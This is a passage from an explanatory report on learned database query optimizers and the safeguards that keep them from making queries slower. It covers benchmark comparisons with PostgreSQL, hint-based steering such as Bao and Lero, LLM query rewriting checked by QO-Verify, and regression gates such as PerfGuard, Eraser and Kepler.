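| Balsa | 134 seconds | 40–85 hours |
| LEON | 58 seconds, plus 9.6 hours choosing plans | 110–130 hours |

LEON took 9.6 hours because it requests cost estimates from PostgreSQL for tens of thousands of partial plans. It took about 6.5 hours to choose a plan for the benchmark's largest query.

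PostgreSQL came out ahead in almost all the experiments, though its lead over some rivals was not significant. Among the learned optimizers, those that stayed closest to PostgreSQL's own did best. HybridQO, which uses a model to choose among plans that the database generates from hints, beat PostgreSQL on some divisions. Bao, which also works through hints, was competitive on the easy and random divisions of this benchmark but on only one of three hard ones. Neo and Balsa, which build whole plans themselves, did much worse. On one of the hard divisions, three of Neo's test queries and 15 of Balsa's training and test queries hit the time limit.

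The fairest train-test split depends on the workload. Recurring jobs on a system like SCOPE resemble the easy split, since the controller has seen the same structure before. PostgreSQL was still competitive on that split, so unfamiliar templates alone don't explain the result.

The study may somewhat underrate the learned optimizers. Bao's designers had trained it on 2,500 extra queries, but Lehmann and colleagues used only the benchmark's own training queries. They also capped LEON's training time. Some earlier papers, however, had favored the learned optimizers. The published settings for Balsa and LEON turned off two of PostgreSQL's methods for reading tables, without explanation. When Lehmann and colleagues turned off the same methods, one query ran 5.5 times faster, but another ran 2.4 times slower. Several papers had also disabled the special search procedure that PostgreSQL uses for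 queries with 12 or more tables. Without it, one query took 272 milliseconds instead of 28, so a learned optimizer that merely matched the plan PostgreSQL finds with the procedure on would have appeared almost ten times faster.

### Plateaus and rebounds

Lee and colleagues followed individual queries through training in experiments published with RELOAD in April 2026. They compared each query with its "expert plan", which here means the plan the database's default optimizer produces. They ran that plan ten times and ignored differences within two standard deviations, so that ordinary fluctuation would not count as a failure.

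Two patterns of failure appeared. In a *plateau*, the learned plan is slower than the expert plan from the start and never catches up, because training has settled on a mediocre plan. In a *rebound*, it beats the expert plan at first and later slows down again. On 26 test queries from templates that the optimizers had not trained on, the counts were:

| Optimizer | Plateaus | Rebounds | Total of 26 |
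|---|---|---|---|
| Bao | 15 | 7 | 22 |
| LOGER | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| LIMAO | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Balsa | 4 | 12 | 16 |
| LIMAO with RELOAD | 7 | 5 | 12 |
| Balsa with RELOAD | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The 58% reported earlier for Balsa comes from a separate comparison, in which Balsa failed to beat the expert plan on 15 of the 26 queries (57.7%).

A plateau is easier to guard against than a rebound, because an engineer who compares the two plans at any time will see that the old one is better and can keep it. With a rebound, the engineer may approve the learned optimizer while the query is fast, and the query then slows down again after a few more rounds of training. Twelve of Balsa's 16 failures were rebounds, which is a good reason to repeat the tests after every retraining.

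RELOAD is an add-on that changes how an existing optimizer trains. It stores partial plans from past runs and retrains most often on recent ones and on those whose running time the model predicted badly. It also groups similar queries to give the model a better starting point. With RELOAD, Balsa's rebounds fell from 12 to 4, but its plateaus rose from 4 to 5.

Balsa with RELOAD took 36% less total time than PostgreSQL on the 26 queries but failed on nine of them. On TPC-DS, it took 2% more total time than PostgreSQL. In all their experiments, Lee and colleagues turned off PostgreSQL's procedure for queries with many tables, which slightly weakened the baseline.

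### When the data or the workload changes

Tian's worry about changing workloads has some experimental support. Lehmann and colleagues trained one Bao model on the benchmark's full database and another after deleting half the films and the rows that depended on them. They then compared the two models on the full database. PostgreSQL's statistics were up to date throughout.

One query took 24 times as long, 8.4 seconds instead of 0.35. Another took 12.2 seconds instead of 2.7. In four training runs of the half-data version, one model hit the time limit on a third query and the other three were 19 seconds slower. A few queries improved, at best by a factor of 1.9. The slowdowns show that fresh statistics were not enough to keep the learned part current. The comparison is between two versions of Bao, so it doesn't measure how many queries became slower than under PostgreSQL.

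Bao's designers hoped that its plan descriptions would cope with such changes. The descriptions contain row counts, costs and types of operation, but not which tables a plan reads, so a new or renamed table should not make the model's predictions worse. But when a database doubles in size, the model receives row counts larger than any in its training data. Lehmann and colleagues saw no remedy except further training on the new data.

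Knob settings tuned for one workload also transfer imperfectly to another. Van Aken and colleagues trained their tuners on TPC-C and then gave them 20 trials on the bank's workload. The tuners improved on the administrators' settings by 3% to 23%, compared with 45% when tuned directly for the bank's workload. None of them enlarged the two buffer caches that mattered most for that workload, probably because TPC-C makes little use of those caches.

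LIMAO, released in 2025, addresses workload drift by storing pieces of learned knowledge and reusing them. In tests by Lee and colleagues, it failed on 17 of 26 queries, one more than Balsa, the system it is built on. But those tests used unfamiliar templates, and LIMAO relies on recurring patterns, so it may do better on a workload that changes gradually.

### Heuristics regress too

The old optimizer isn't necessarily safe either, because a new version of its hand-written rules can make some jobs slower. The hundreds of slowdowns that Microsoft's engineers investigated by hand before PerfGuard came from testing SCOPE optimizer releases in general, not only those with a learned model.

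An ordinary administrative change can also cause regressions, even with no learned component involved. Deeds, Suciu and Balazinska (2022), in *SafeBound*, added indexes to PostgreSQL databases and found that 259 queries became slower, taking 3.3 times as long on average. The four sets of test queries contain 1,329 queries in all, so if each counts once, about one in five slowed down after a change that most administrators would expect to help. The main cause was again an underestimated row count, which made the new index look better than a hash join.

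Deeds and colleagues then replaced PostgreSQL's estimates with guaranteed upper bounds. The number of slower queries fell to 129, and the average slowdown fell to 1.7 times. Their system, SafeBound, records how often each value occurs in a column and sorts these frequencies from highest to lowest. To bound the size of a join, it assumes the worst case, in which the most frequent values in one table match the most frequent in the other.

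Suppose two tables have eight rows each, and the join column in both contains the same four values, with frequencies 5, 1, 1 and 1. PostgreSQL's formula estimates that the join returns 8 × 8 ÷ 4 = 16 rows. SafeBound's upper bound is 5×5 + 1×1 + 1×1 + 1×1 = 28. The true number is 28 if the frequent value is the same in both tables and 12 if it is not. PostgreSQL's estimate is too low in the first case, while SafeBound's bound is too high in the second but never too low. SafeBound also compresses the lists of frequencies and keeps separate lists for common filters, both in ways that preserve the bound.

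SafeBound removed half the slowdowns without learning from past queries. It is a useful comparison for any learned controller, because a more cautious estimate may provide part of the benefit expected from learning. Repairing the estimates also helps safeguards that reject a learned plan and fall back on PostgreSQL's, since that plan can be disastrous too and better estimates make this less likely.

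The fastest queries often ran slower with SafeBound because its high estimates steer the optimizer away from risky but fast plans. Pessimistic estimates also don't always prevent severe slowdowns. A simpler estimator of the same family, whose bounds are not guaranteed, led PostgreSQL to choose a join order that made one query 1,500 times slower. Deeds and colleagues do not consider SafeBound ready for production. It has to read every row in the database to build its statistics, and it cannot yet update them when the data changes without recomputing them.

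## Steering the old optimizer with hints

A learned controller that picks hints has far less freedom than one that builds query plans, because it chooses from a set of options and the existing optimizer turns that choice into a plan. Marcus, Negi and colleagues (2020) built *Bao*, the best-known system of this kind, after their experience with Neo. They argued that replacing the whole optimizer threw away decades of hand-written knowledge, and that a model only needed to steer the old optimizer away from its mistakes.

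### How Bao chooses a plan

Bao's menu has 48 *hint sets*. Each allows some of three join methods (hash, nested-loop and merge, which reads two sorted inputs side by side) and some of three ways to read a table, and forbids the others. For each query, Bao takes these steps:

1. The database's own optimizer plans the query 48 times, once under each hint set. Some of the plans may be identical.
2. Bao describes each plan as a tree. For every operation, the tree records its type, the optimizer's estimates of rows and cost, and optionally how much of the table is already in memory.
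3. A neural network predicts how long each plan will take.
4. The database runs the plan with the shortest predicted time, and Bao records the actual time.
5. After every 100 queries, Bao retrains the network on the latest 2,000 records.

The network uses *tree convolution*, which slides small tree-shaped filters over the plan. Each filter responds to a pattern, such as one hash join feeding another. Later layers combine these into larger patterns, such as a long chain of merge joins. When Marcus and colleagues replaced the network with simpler fitted models, Bao never matched PostgreSQL's performance.

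If Bao always used its best current model, it might never try a plan that the model wrongly predicted to be slow. It therefore uses *Thompson sampling*, which picks a model at random from those that fit the evidence and uses it until the next retraining. Bao approximates this by training each model on a random resample of its records. It draws *n* times with replacement from its *n* records, so some appear several times and others not at all. The chance of leaving out a given record is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37%. If Bao has tried a type of plan only once, more than a third of the training sets will lack that record, and a model trained without it may predict that such plans are fast. If there are ten records of a type, the chance of leaving them all out is about 1 in 22,000. Bao therefore experiments mostly with plans for which it has few records. Unlike OtterTune's trials at the bank, these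 experiments run on users' own queries.

Marcus and colleagues tested Bao in 2020 on 5,000 queries over film data. On one type of rented server, the 99th-percentile query time fell from 130 seconds under PostgreSQL's optimizer to under 20. On a larger one, the whole workload took just over three hours instead of more than six. Most of the gain came from the slowest queries, but the median gap between Bao's plan and the best of the 48 was also significantly smaller than PostgreSQL's. Against a commercial database with a better optimizer, Bao saved only about 20%.

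In a 2020 test on the Join Order Benchmark's 113 queries, which were excluded from Bao's training, three queries regressed, each by less than three seconds, and ten ran more than 20 seconds faster. Lehmann and colleagues later got much weaker results with far fewer training queries, so the 2020 figures reflect Bao's performance after ample training on a similar workload.

### Correct answers, unlimited running times

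A learned optimizer can fail by returning a wrong answer or by taking too long. Hints protect only against wrong answers, because they rule out plans without adding any. Marcus and colleagues assume that every remaining plan is correct, which depends on the optimizer having no bugs. They also assume that engineers know in advance which hint sets are valid. For example, forbidding all three join methods would leave no way to join two tables.

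Nothing similar limits the running time. In the film database, forbidding nested loops saves two hours on the query about Parisian actors. Suppose another query finds one person by name and lists their roles, and the database has indexes on `person.name` and `role.person_id`. A nested loop can use the indexes to find the person and fetch about 36 roles, which might take a millisecond. If a hint forbids nested loops, a hash join has to read all 36 million rows of `role`, which takes 3.6 seconds at ten million rows a second. The answer is the same, but r is about 3,600. The optimizer has to use the hash join even if it correctly estimates that the join is slow.

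Marcus and colleagues found that forbidding nested loops made query 16b of the Join Order Benchmark three times faster but query 24b almost 50 times slower. Forbidding nested loops was the best single hint set for their whole workload, yet applying it to every query was significantly worse than running PostgreSQL without hints. All of Bao's benefit therefore depends on choosing the right hint for each query.

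Marcus and colleagues also added a deliberately bad hint set to the ones Bao could choose from. It forced joins that pair every row of one table with every row of another, which made plans 100 times slower than the best ones. Bao chose it once and never again, because the network learned to recognize such plans from a single example. In another test, an added hint set gave the best plan for an hour and then switched to the same slow joins. Bao soon stopped using it. Bao recovered quickly in both tests, but it had to run a bad plan before it could learn to avoid similar ones.

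Hints make such failures easier to repair. An engineer can see which hint set Bao chose for a slow query and write a rule that excludes that hint set. A plan built entirely by a neural network has no single setting to turn off.

### A much larger menu on SCOPE

Bao plans each query under every hint set, which would not work on SCOPE because its 256 optimizer rules can be turned on or off in 2²⁵⁶ combinations. *Steering Query Optimizers* (Negi, Interlandi and colleagues, 2021) adapts the approach by first finding each job's *span*, the set of rules that can change its plan. A span has about ten rules on average, which leaves roughly 1,000 combinations, though some jobs have many more.

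According to Zhang and colleagues, the search at the time drew 1,000 combinations at random from the job's span, had the optimizer plan the job under each, and selected the ten with the most promising estimated costs. Engineers re-ran the job with those ten in a pre-production environment. If the fastest beat the default, it became the setting for the job's next run. On workloads that included 150,000 daily jobs, Negi and colleagues reported average time savings of 7–30%, and up to 90% for some jobs.

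The same freedom produced regressions. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues reported that the worst regression observed in the earlier study, when randomly chosen rule changes were applied without validation, was 100%. The job used twice as much CPU and input/output time as it did under the default rules, so r = 2 for resources, which is only weak evidence of how long users waited. Larger regressions are possible.

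In a later experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed one random rule per job and stopped using the optimizer's cost estimates to filter out bad plans. Test runs that normally took half a day had not finished after three days, because some plans were orders of magnitude slower than the baseline. Limiting each job to one rule change, as their production system QO-Advisor does, therefore does not prevent severe regressions by itself.

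The cost estimates identified the worst plans but were a poor guide to the rest. Zhang and colleagues compared estimated and actual changes for 950 jobs and found that over 40% of those with large estimated improvements ran slower. About 18% of random rule changes failed to produce a plan, but these failures are harmless because engineers can detect them before the job runs.

### Ranking plans instead of predicting their times

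To choose the fastest plan, a model only has to rank the plans correctly. *Lero* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) uses this to simplify the learning problem, training its optimizer on pairs of plans for the same query, labeled only by which one ran faster.

The network gives each plan P a score s(P), and lower is better. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

probability that P₂ is faster than P₁ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(s(P₁) − s(P₂)))

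If P₁ scores 2.0 and P₂ scores 0.5, the probability is about 82%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed orders as likely as possible. The scores have no unit, so a plan that takes an hour need not score 3,600 times as high as one that takes a second. Because each plan has a single score, the comparisons are always consistent, and Lero runs the plan with the lowest score.

The order of plans by speed is also more stable than their running times. If a table doubles in size, every plan that reads it may slow down, and a model that predicts seconds has to relearn all those times, but the faster of two plans often remains faster. Comparing plans also gives more training examples per query, since five plans make ten pairs.

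Lero also generates its candidate plans differently. It multiplies the optimizer's row-count estimates by 1/100, 1/10, 1, 10 or 100 and has the optimizer plan the query with each set of altered estimates. Each set changes the estimates for only one group size, such as single tables, pairs of tables or groups of three. For the three-table film query, this gives at most 15 plans. One set raises the estimated number of matching people from 1 to 100, which is still 20 times too low but is enough to make a nested loop over `role` look much worse than a hash join. Like hints, the altered estimates affect only which correct plan the optimizer chooses.

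Whole-query hints can rule out the best plan. If one part of a query needs an indexed nested loop and another needs a merge join, a hint that forbids either method for the whole query makes one part slow. Changing the row counts can lead the optimizer to choose a different method for each part. Zhu and colleagues compared the two menus:

| Benchmark | Menu | Different plans per query | Faster than PostgreSQL's plan | Slower than PostgreSQL's plan |
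|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film data | Lero's | 9 | 47% | 42% |
| Film data | Hint sets | 16 | 36% | 57% |
| STATS | Lero's | 5 | 31% | 49% |
| STATS | Hint sets | 19 | 25% | 69% |
| TPC-H | Lero's | 7 | 24% | 64% |
| TPC-H | Hint sets | 15 | 6% | 88% |

Lero's set of candidate plans was smaller and better on all three, but it still contained many slow plans. On TPC-H, a model that picked at random from either set would slow down most queries.

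Results on STATS, a benchmark built on data from a statistics question-and-answer site, show how this affects regressions. Of 146 test queries, Lero slowed 9 by more than a second and sped up 33 significantly, while Bao slowed 29 and improved 26. Lero's largest slowdown was 246 seconds and Bao's was 1,276 seconds, or about 21 minutes. The queries were already very long, and Zhu and colleagues give the relative slowdowns as 5.2% and 46.5%. Neither would count as a regression under the 1.5× threshold that Wu and colleagues use for index tuning.

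Bao still cut total time on STATS from 20.2 hours to 15.3, though it slowed more queries than it improved. Lero took 11.3 hours, partly because it also ran plans it had not chosen on idle machines and learned from the results. When Zhu and colleagues gave a version of Bao the same data, its total fell to 13.9 hours, but it still slowed 29 queries, so more data alone did not fix the regressions.

The Lero team ran these tests itself, and the results don't carry over to every system. *LQRS* found that Lero made the Join Order Benchmark more than five times slower on Spark SQL. Better ranking doesn't protect a query whose plans are unlike any in the training data.

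### What a small menu gives up

A longer list of candidate plans is more likely to contain an excellent one, but it also worsens the optimizer's curse, and the model needs more training to tell the plans apart.

Marcus and colleagues measured the trade-off by comparing Bao with Neo, which can build any valid plan. On a stable set of queries, Neo took 24 hours to overtake PostgreSQL and 65 to overtake Bao, and its plans were better from then on. When the queries changed over time, Neo took 42 hours to overtake PostgreSQL and still hadn't caught up with Bao when the test ended at 72 hours. They also tried letting Bao combine parts of plans from different hint sets, but the number of choices grew exponentially with the number of tables, and they couldn't get the model to converge.

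Zhu and colleagues considered a menu broad enough to guarantee a good plan, which would scale the estimate for every part of a query separately. A four-table query has up to 15 parts, so five scaling factors would give 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, combinations. If each factor is ten times the one before, and under some assumptions about the cost model, this menu would guarantee only that at least one plan costs no more than 10,000 times the optimum. Lero's actual menu for such a query has at most 20 entries and no guarantee.

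Another way to keep the menu short is to build a separate one for each query. Anneser, Tatbul and colleagues (2023) automated this in *AutoSteer* so that engineers don't have to select hint sets by hand for every database. AutoSteer turns off optimizer rules to see which ones change the query's plan. It then runs the query with each of those rules disabled in turn and combines the hints that helped into larger sets. They applied it to five open-source databases and tested it on a production workload at Meta. It matched Bao on PostgreSQL without Bao's hand-picked menu and improved on PrestoDB's own optimizer by up to 40%. The trial runs can be slow, so finding a good menu requires somewhere safe to test it.

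### When a language model rewrites the query

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of LLMs* (2024) describes a system in which a language model turns the query's text into numbers that a smaller model uses to choose hints for the optimizer. If those numbers represent the query poorly, it may run slowly, but its answer can't change.

Free-form changes lack that protection. In *Making Databases Faster with LLM Evolutionary Sampling* (2026), GPT-5 edited query plans directly and made some queries up to 4.78 times faster. Other systems have a language model rewrite the SQL. *Query Rewriting via LLMs* (2025) notes that earlier rewriting systems were prone to errors in both syntax and meaning. Unlike a syntax error, which stops the query, an error in meaning may return a plausible wrong answer.

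Language models often change a query's results when they rewrite it. In *Leveraging Query Optimizers to Verify the Soundness of LLM-based Query Rewrites*, a Microsoft study presented in January 2026, Narasayya and Chaudhuri had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 rewrite queries for SQL Server. They added 118 queries from four customer databases to the standard benchmarks, because the models had probably seen advice on tuning the benchmarks during training. About 32% of the rewrites returned different results from the original query.

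Matching results don't prove that a rewrite is correct. The film query lists an actor-film pair twice if the actor plays two roles in that film. If a rewrite lists each pair only once, and no matching actor has two roles in one film yet, both versions return the same rows. The error appears only when someone adds a second role.

Narasayya and Chaudhuri therefore built QO-Verify, which uses the optimizer's own *transformation rules* as a proof system. Each rule changes the form of a query without changing its result. One rule swaps the two sides of an ordinary join, for example, and another changes which of several joins comes first. SQL Server has more than 325 such rules, many of them written for the complicated queries that defeat other tools. QO-Verify works as follows:

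1. The optimizer applies its rules to the original query Q and collects all the equivalent forms it can reach. QO-Verify turns off the usual time limits and the shortcuts that skip expensive-looking forms.
2. The optimizer does the same for the rewritten query Q′.
3. QO-Verify looks for a form F that appears in both collections. If it finds one, it returns "True", and otherwise "Unknown".

If the rules are correct, Q gives the same result as F, and F the same as Q′, so Q and Q′ are equivalent on any data. For example, if Q joins `person` to `role` first and Q′ joins `role` to `movie` first, applying the two join rules turns one order into the other. The optimizer stores shared parts only once, which keeps the search manageable. The median check takes about 1.2 seconds.

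QO-Verify verified 37% of more than 3,100 candidates, all of which had matched the original query's results on the database at hand. The other 63%, marked "unknown", may still be correct, because QO-Verify can't prove an equivalence if the optimizer lacks a rule needed to connect the two forms. Narasayya and Chaudhuri consider this a likely reason for the low figure. They found fast, apparently correct rewrites that SQL Server had no rules to produce, including some that avoided computing similar parts of a query twice. These rewrites are the most likely to add something new, because the optimizer could not have found them itself.

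Requiring a proof therefore gives up much of the speedup. For the median customer query, the best rewrite with matching results saved 29% of running time, but the best verified rewrite saved only 2%. At the 90th percentile the savings were 81% and 63%, so some large gains remained. Some of the rewrites with matching results may fail on other data, so part of the lost speedup may have been unsafe. For a quarter of the customer queries, even the best verified rewrite was at least 2% slower than the original.

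Verified rewrites thus need a separate speed test, just as hints do. *Verified LLM-Based Query Rewriting for Microsoft SQL Server* (Lee, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that performs both checks. It discards every rewrite that QO-Verify can't prove correct and times the others. If the original query takes 20 seconds and the user wants at least a 50% improvement, the tool stops any rewrite that runs longer than 10 seconds. In the paper's example, the tool considered five rewrites and ran only two. One wasn't fast enough, and the other cut the query's running time by more than 98%.

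Microsoft also offers a simpler tool, the Query Hint Recommendation tool for SQL Server, which looks for hints that speed up a single query. It runs the query repeatedly with different hints, for up to 300 seconds by default, according to Brent Ozar's *SSMS v22 Query Hint Recommendation Tool*. The tool first appeared in a preview release of SQL Server Management Studio 22, Microsoft's program for administering databases, and Microsoft's installation page still labels the tool a preview. The hint that tests fastest today may not be the fastest after the data change, and Microsoft advises users to remove a hint once they have fixed the underlying problem.

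A learned controller that can only choose hints cannot make a query return the wrong answer, however badly its model predicts, as long as the optimizer itself is correct. It can still choose the slowest plan the hints allow. Preventing that requires a way to recognize a likely regression and keep the baseline's plan.

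## Predicting regressions and declining the change

A *gate* is a check that decides, before a learned decision takes effect, whether to use it or keep the baseline. For a database query, the optimizer makes a baseline plan and a plan with the learned change. The gate compares the two without running the learned plan. If a regression looks likely, the database uses the baseline plan, and the query takes about as long as it would have without the learned controller.

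Making a second plan takes little time compared with running a large job, but the time adds up when a tuner considers thousands of changes. To evaluate a possible index, for example, a tuner makes a *what-if call*, in which the optimizer plans a query as if the index existed. Siddiqui and Wu (2023) report in *ML-Powered Index Tuning* that these calls take 70–80% of a leading tuner's running time. A gate that compares plans needs them too. Siddiqui and Wu describe a trade-off between the optimizer's cost estimates, which are quick but often wrong, and real running times, which are accurate but slow to collect. A gate tries to get some of that accuracy by learning from past runs.

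### Why an accurate detector can be useless

Suppose engineers consider 1,000 changes, of which 50 would cause severe regressions and 950 would be improvements. A detector catches 80% of the regressions and raises a false alarm on 10% of the improvements.

| | Gate keeps the baseline | Gate allows the change |
|---|---|---|
| 50 severe regressions | 40 | 10 |
| 950 improvements | 95 | 855 |

The gate admits 10 severe regressions and rejects 95 good changes. Only 40 of its 135 warnings are correct, because good changes far outnumber severe regressions and even a low false-alarm rate therefore produces many false alarms. Still, severe regressions fall from 5% of proposed changes to 1.2% of admitted ones.

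Accuracy, the share of all changes that a detector classifies correctly, is a poor measure here. This detector is 89.5% accurate. A detector that never warns is 95% accurate and useless. Researchers therefore often report the *F1 score*, which combines *precision* (the share of warnings that are correct, here 30%) with *recall* (the share of regressions caught, here 80%):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

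The detector above scores 0.43, and one that never warns scores 0.

The F1 score does not measure how much time each mistake wastes. This gate prevents 40 regressions and blocks 95 improvements, so it saves time overall only if the average regression adds more than about 2.4 times (95 ÷ 40) as much time as the average improvement saves. If a regression adds 90 minutes and an improvement saves 2, the gate prevents 3,600 minutes of delay and gives up 190 minutes of savings. If both are about 2 minutes, the workload would finish sooner without the gate.

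### PerfGuard: predicting the difference between two plans

PerfGuard, Microsoft's gate for SCOPE, learns from jobs that engineers have run with and without a change. It predicts the relative difference in performance between two plans, rather than how long each will take. Scores range from −1 to 1, and negative scores mean regressions.

Ammerlaan and colleagues argue that this difference is easier to predict than either cost, because both plans belong to the same job and comparing them reduces the influence of the machines they run on. Some differences between the plans are also informative by themselves. Moving data between machines is slow, so a new plan that leaves out one such step is probably faster, even if nobody can predict how long either plan will take.

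PerfGuard's main model treats each plan as a graph of operations. It first combines each operation's description with those of its neighbors, because an operation's performance depends on where it sits in the plan. It then relates every operation in the new plan to those in the old one to focus the comparison on what changed. The last layers turn the result into a score.

The reported average error was about 0.12. A score *s* corresponds to a regression ratio of r = (1 − s) ÷ (1 + s), so an error of 0.12 would make an unaffected job look 21% faster or 27% slower. Most jobs changed very little, and Ammerlaan and colleagues call an error of this size "very significant" because it can turn a predicted improvement into a predicted regression. When the models predicted only whether a SCOPE job would improve or regress, they were right 50–58% of the time. The optimizer's cost estimates did no better,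 flagging 53% of the regressions but also 51% of the improvements.

In a smaller test on Spark, the best model caught 21 of 30 regressions. That test used only 99 benchmark queries, and Ammerlaan and colleagues expect lower accuracy on other queries.

With errors this large, PerfGuard is more useful for choosing which jobs to test than for approving changes. Jobs with a predicted regression keep the baseline, and engineers re-run jobs with a predicted improvement to find the mistakes. Ammerlaan and colleagues put the share of wrong selections, meaning jobs that regressed despite a predicted improvement, at about 20%. At their recommended setting, which re-runs 60% of jobs and saves 30% of the testing cost, the share is about 5%.

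### Eraser: checking where the model is reliable

Eraser is an add-on to a learned optimizer. It filters the candidate plans, including the standard optimizer's plan, in two stages.

Eraser's first stage handles unexpected plans, which have a feature value that never occurred in training. It generates test queries with such values (200 for each benchmark), runs them, and checks the learned optimizer's predictions. If the predictions for a value are poor, Eraser rejects every plan that contains it. Weng and colleagues assume that adding more unfamiliar values to such a plan would only make the predictions worse.

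The second stage sorts the remaining plans into groups and measures how consistent the model's errors are within each group. If the model predicts about half the true time for every plan in a group, Eraser can double those predictions and use them. If the predictions in a group range from a tenth to twice the true time, no single correction would fix them, so Eraser discards those plans. For an optimizer such as Lero, which only ranks plans, Eraser measures how often the rankings are right and ignores unreliable rankings.

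Weng and colleagues tested Eraser on Lero, on HyperQO (which already has its own protection against regressions) and on a version of PerfGuard that chose among Lero's candidate plans. With only a quarter of the training data, the average times per query were:

| Learned optimizer | Film data, alone | Film data, with Eraser | STATS, alone | STATS, with Eraser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lero | 7.8 s | 4.2 s | 13.4 s | 12.2 s |
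| HyperQO | 5.9 s | 4.1 s | 12.9 s | 11.3 s |
| PerfGuard | 4.7 s | 4.2 s | 19.8 s | 12.2 s |

On TPC-H, Eraser changed the averages by less than 1%. The checks themselves took at most 24 milliseconds per query.

When a learned optimizer was slower than PostgreSQL, Eraser brought it back to about PostgreSQL's speed or slightly better. It mainly prevented losses. Lee and colleagues describe its method as deliberately narrowing the choice of plans. On the film data, the filter for unfamiliar values alone removed 68% of the time Lero lost to regressions, the grouping alone removed 57%, and the two together removed 96%.

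The results for severe regressions are less reassuring. After Lero trained on all the data and became faster than PostgreSQL overall, Eraser kept every plan that took more than twice as long as PostgreSQL's. Eraser removes plans in groups, and the groups with these regressions also contained many plans with large gains. In these tests, Weng and colleagues set Eraser to give up one minute of gains if that prevented at least 0.8 minutes of regressions. That setting suits someone who wants the lowest total time, but a team whose nightly job must meet a deadline would need an extra penalty for severe regressions.

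### Kepler: falling back when confidence is low

*Kepler* (Doshi, Zhuang and colleagues, 2023) describes a Google system that makes the prediction problem much narrower by using a separate model for each query template, such as the film query with different cities and countries filled in. Kepler finds candidate plans by altering row-count estimates, much as Lero does, and runs them on training queries. A neural network then learns which plan is fastest for which values. If its confidence is below 0.9, the database uses the built-in optimizer's plan.

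This works only if confidence falls when the input values are unlike those in the training data. Kepler's network is designed to keep different inputs apart in its internal representations. Its last layer is a Gaussian process, the type of model OtterTune uses, so its uncertainty rises for unfamiliar inputs.

Doshi and colleagues tested this on a template that queries data from the Stack Exchange websites. They left out of training either websites making up as much as 20% of the workload or the most recent 20% of dates. They counted a query as a regression if it ran at least 10% slower than with PostgreSQL's plan.

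| Left out of training | Fallback | Speed relative to PostgreSQL | Regressions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some websites | Off | 0.78× | 23.8% |
| Some websites | On | 1.00× | 0.2% |
| Latest dates | Off | 1.87× | 3.3% |
| Latest dates | On | 1.82× | 0.1% |

With unfamiliar websites, the fallback prevented almost all the regressions and left the workload at PostgreSQL's speed, though even perfect choices would have made it only 1.04× as fast. With unfamiliar dates, Kepler kept about 95% of the gain and still avoided nearly all the regressions. This is the best evidence that a learned system can detect unfamiliar inputs and decline to act on them.

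However, the test covers only one template and one kind of unfamiliarity. Kepler assumes that the database's settings and data distribution stay fixed, or change slowly enough for retraining to keep up. The network's only inputs are the values in the query, so if a table suddenly grew tenfold, the same values would still look familiar and the network could stay confident in a plan that had become slow. Training also took an average of 39 days of processor time per template, which makes sense only for templates that run very often.

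*Delta* (2025) applies a similar check to whole queries. Before planning, it measures how far a query lies from the training queries, adjusting for the variance and correlation of their features. Queries that are too far away go to the standard optimizer. Delta ran its workload 2.34 times as fast as PostgreSQL, but that overall speedup doesn't show how many regressions the check prevented.

### Testing gates on unfamiliar databases

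Microsoft's Azure SQL Database can create indexes automatically, and Wu and colleagues cite a report that it had to remove about 11% of them because queries became slower. To study such regressions, they collected 1.2 million pairs of query plans from 14 workloads (four benchmarks and ten from customers). In each pair, one plan came from before an index change and the other from after it. They used Microsoft's own index tuner in three settings:

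- *One-shot*: the tuner recommends all the indexes it wants for a query at once.
- *Incremental*: it adds one index at a time until it has no more to recommend.
- *Evolutionary*: the study compares different subsets of the recommended indexes, to simulate administrators adding and dropping indexes over time.

With a threshold of r = 1.5, the results were:

| Setting | Plan pairs | Regressions | Total time before | Total time after |
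|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 724 | 46 (6.4%) | 5.4 hours | 2.9 hours |
| Incremental | 988 | 101 (10.2%) | 11.1 hours | 15.1 hours |
| Evolutionary | 1.17 million | 86,966 (7.4%) | 7,277 hours | 4,559 hours |

Only incremental tuning raised total time, by 36%. Eight plan changes at one customer caused most of that increase, raising their combined time from about 8 minutes to 3.3 hours. A gate that caught only those eight changes would have prevented most of the increase.

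Wu and colleagues then tested three neural detectors. Each detector turned the two plans into lists of numbers, took the difference, and used it to predict whether the new plan would regress. They trained each detector on 13 workloads and tested it on the fourteenth, whose database was not in its training data.

Two of the three detectors had F1 scores of zero in almost all cases. They behaved like a detector that never warns, yet they had higher accuracy than the third. Giving regressions more weight during training didn't help much. The third detector, AMA, used hand-picked features. It caught some regressions, but on several workloads its false alarms and misses left total time higher than if every index change had gone ahead.

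The neural detectors might have done better with more data or computing power. One-shot and incremental tuning provided few training examples, and two of the detectors didn't finish training on the much larger evolutionary set within 48 hours. But a cloud provider that wants to protect new customers is also short of training data, because it has no past regressions from their databases to learn from.

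### A hand-built detector for nested-loop joins

Wu and colleagues traced 23 of the 28 largest regressions to a new, inefficient nested-loop join. As in the SafeBound tests, an underestimated row count usually led to the bad join. In the other five, the new plan lacked an optimization that the old one had, such as filtering or summarizing rows early.

Forbidding nested-loop joins would prevent the 23 regressions but also lose most of the benefit of the indexes. The detector therefore has to separate harmful nested loops from useful ones. It assumes that the old plan has already run, so the true row counts for its steps are known. It works as follows:

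1. Find a nested-loop join that appears only in the new plan and reads a single table on its right-hand side. Ignore it if it makes up less than 10% of the plan's estimated cost or if the query is among the fastest tenth of the workload.
2. For each of the join's two inputs, look for a step in the old plan that produces the same rows. Divide that step's true row count by its estimate. If the result is below 1, or if no such step exists, use 1. This gives two correction factors, *f* for the left input and *g* for the right.
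3. Recalculate the cost of the new join. If the old plan contains an equivalent join, recalculate its cost in the same way.
4. Warn if the new plan now costs more than the old one.

The recosting formula depends on the type of join:

nested loop: left + f × g × (right + join)
other joins: left + right + f × g × join

Here "left" and "right" are the estimated costs of producing the two inputs, and "join" is the cost of matching the rows.

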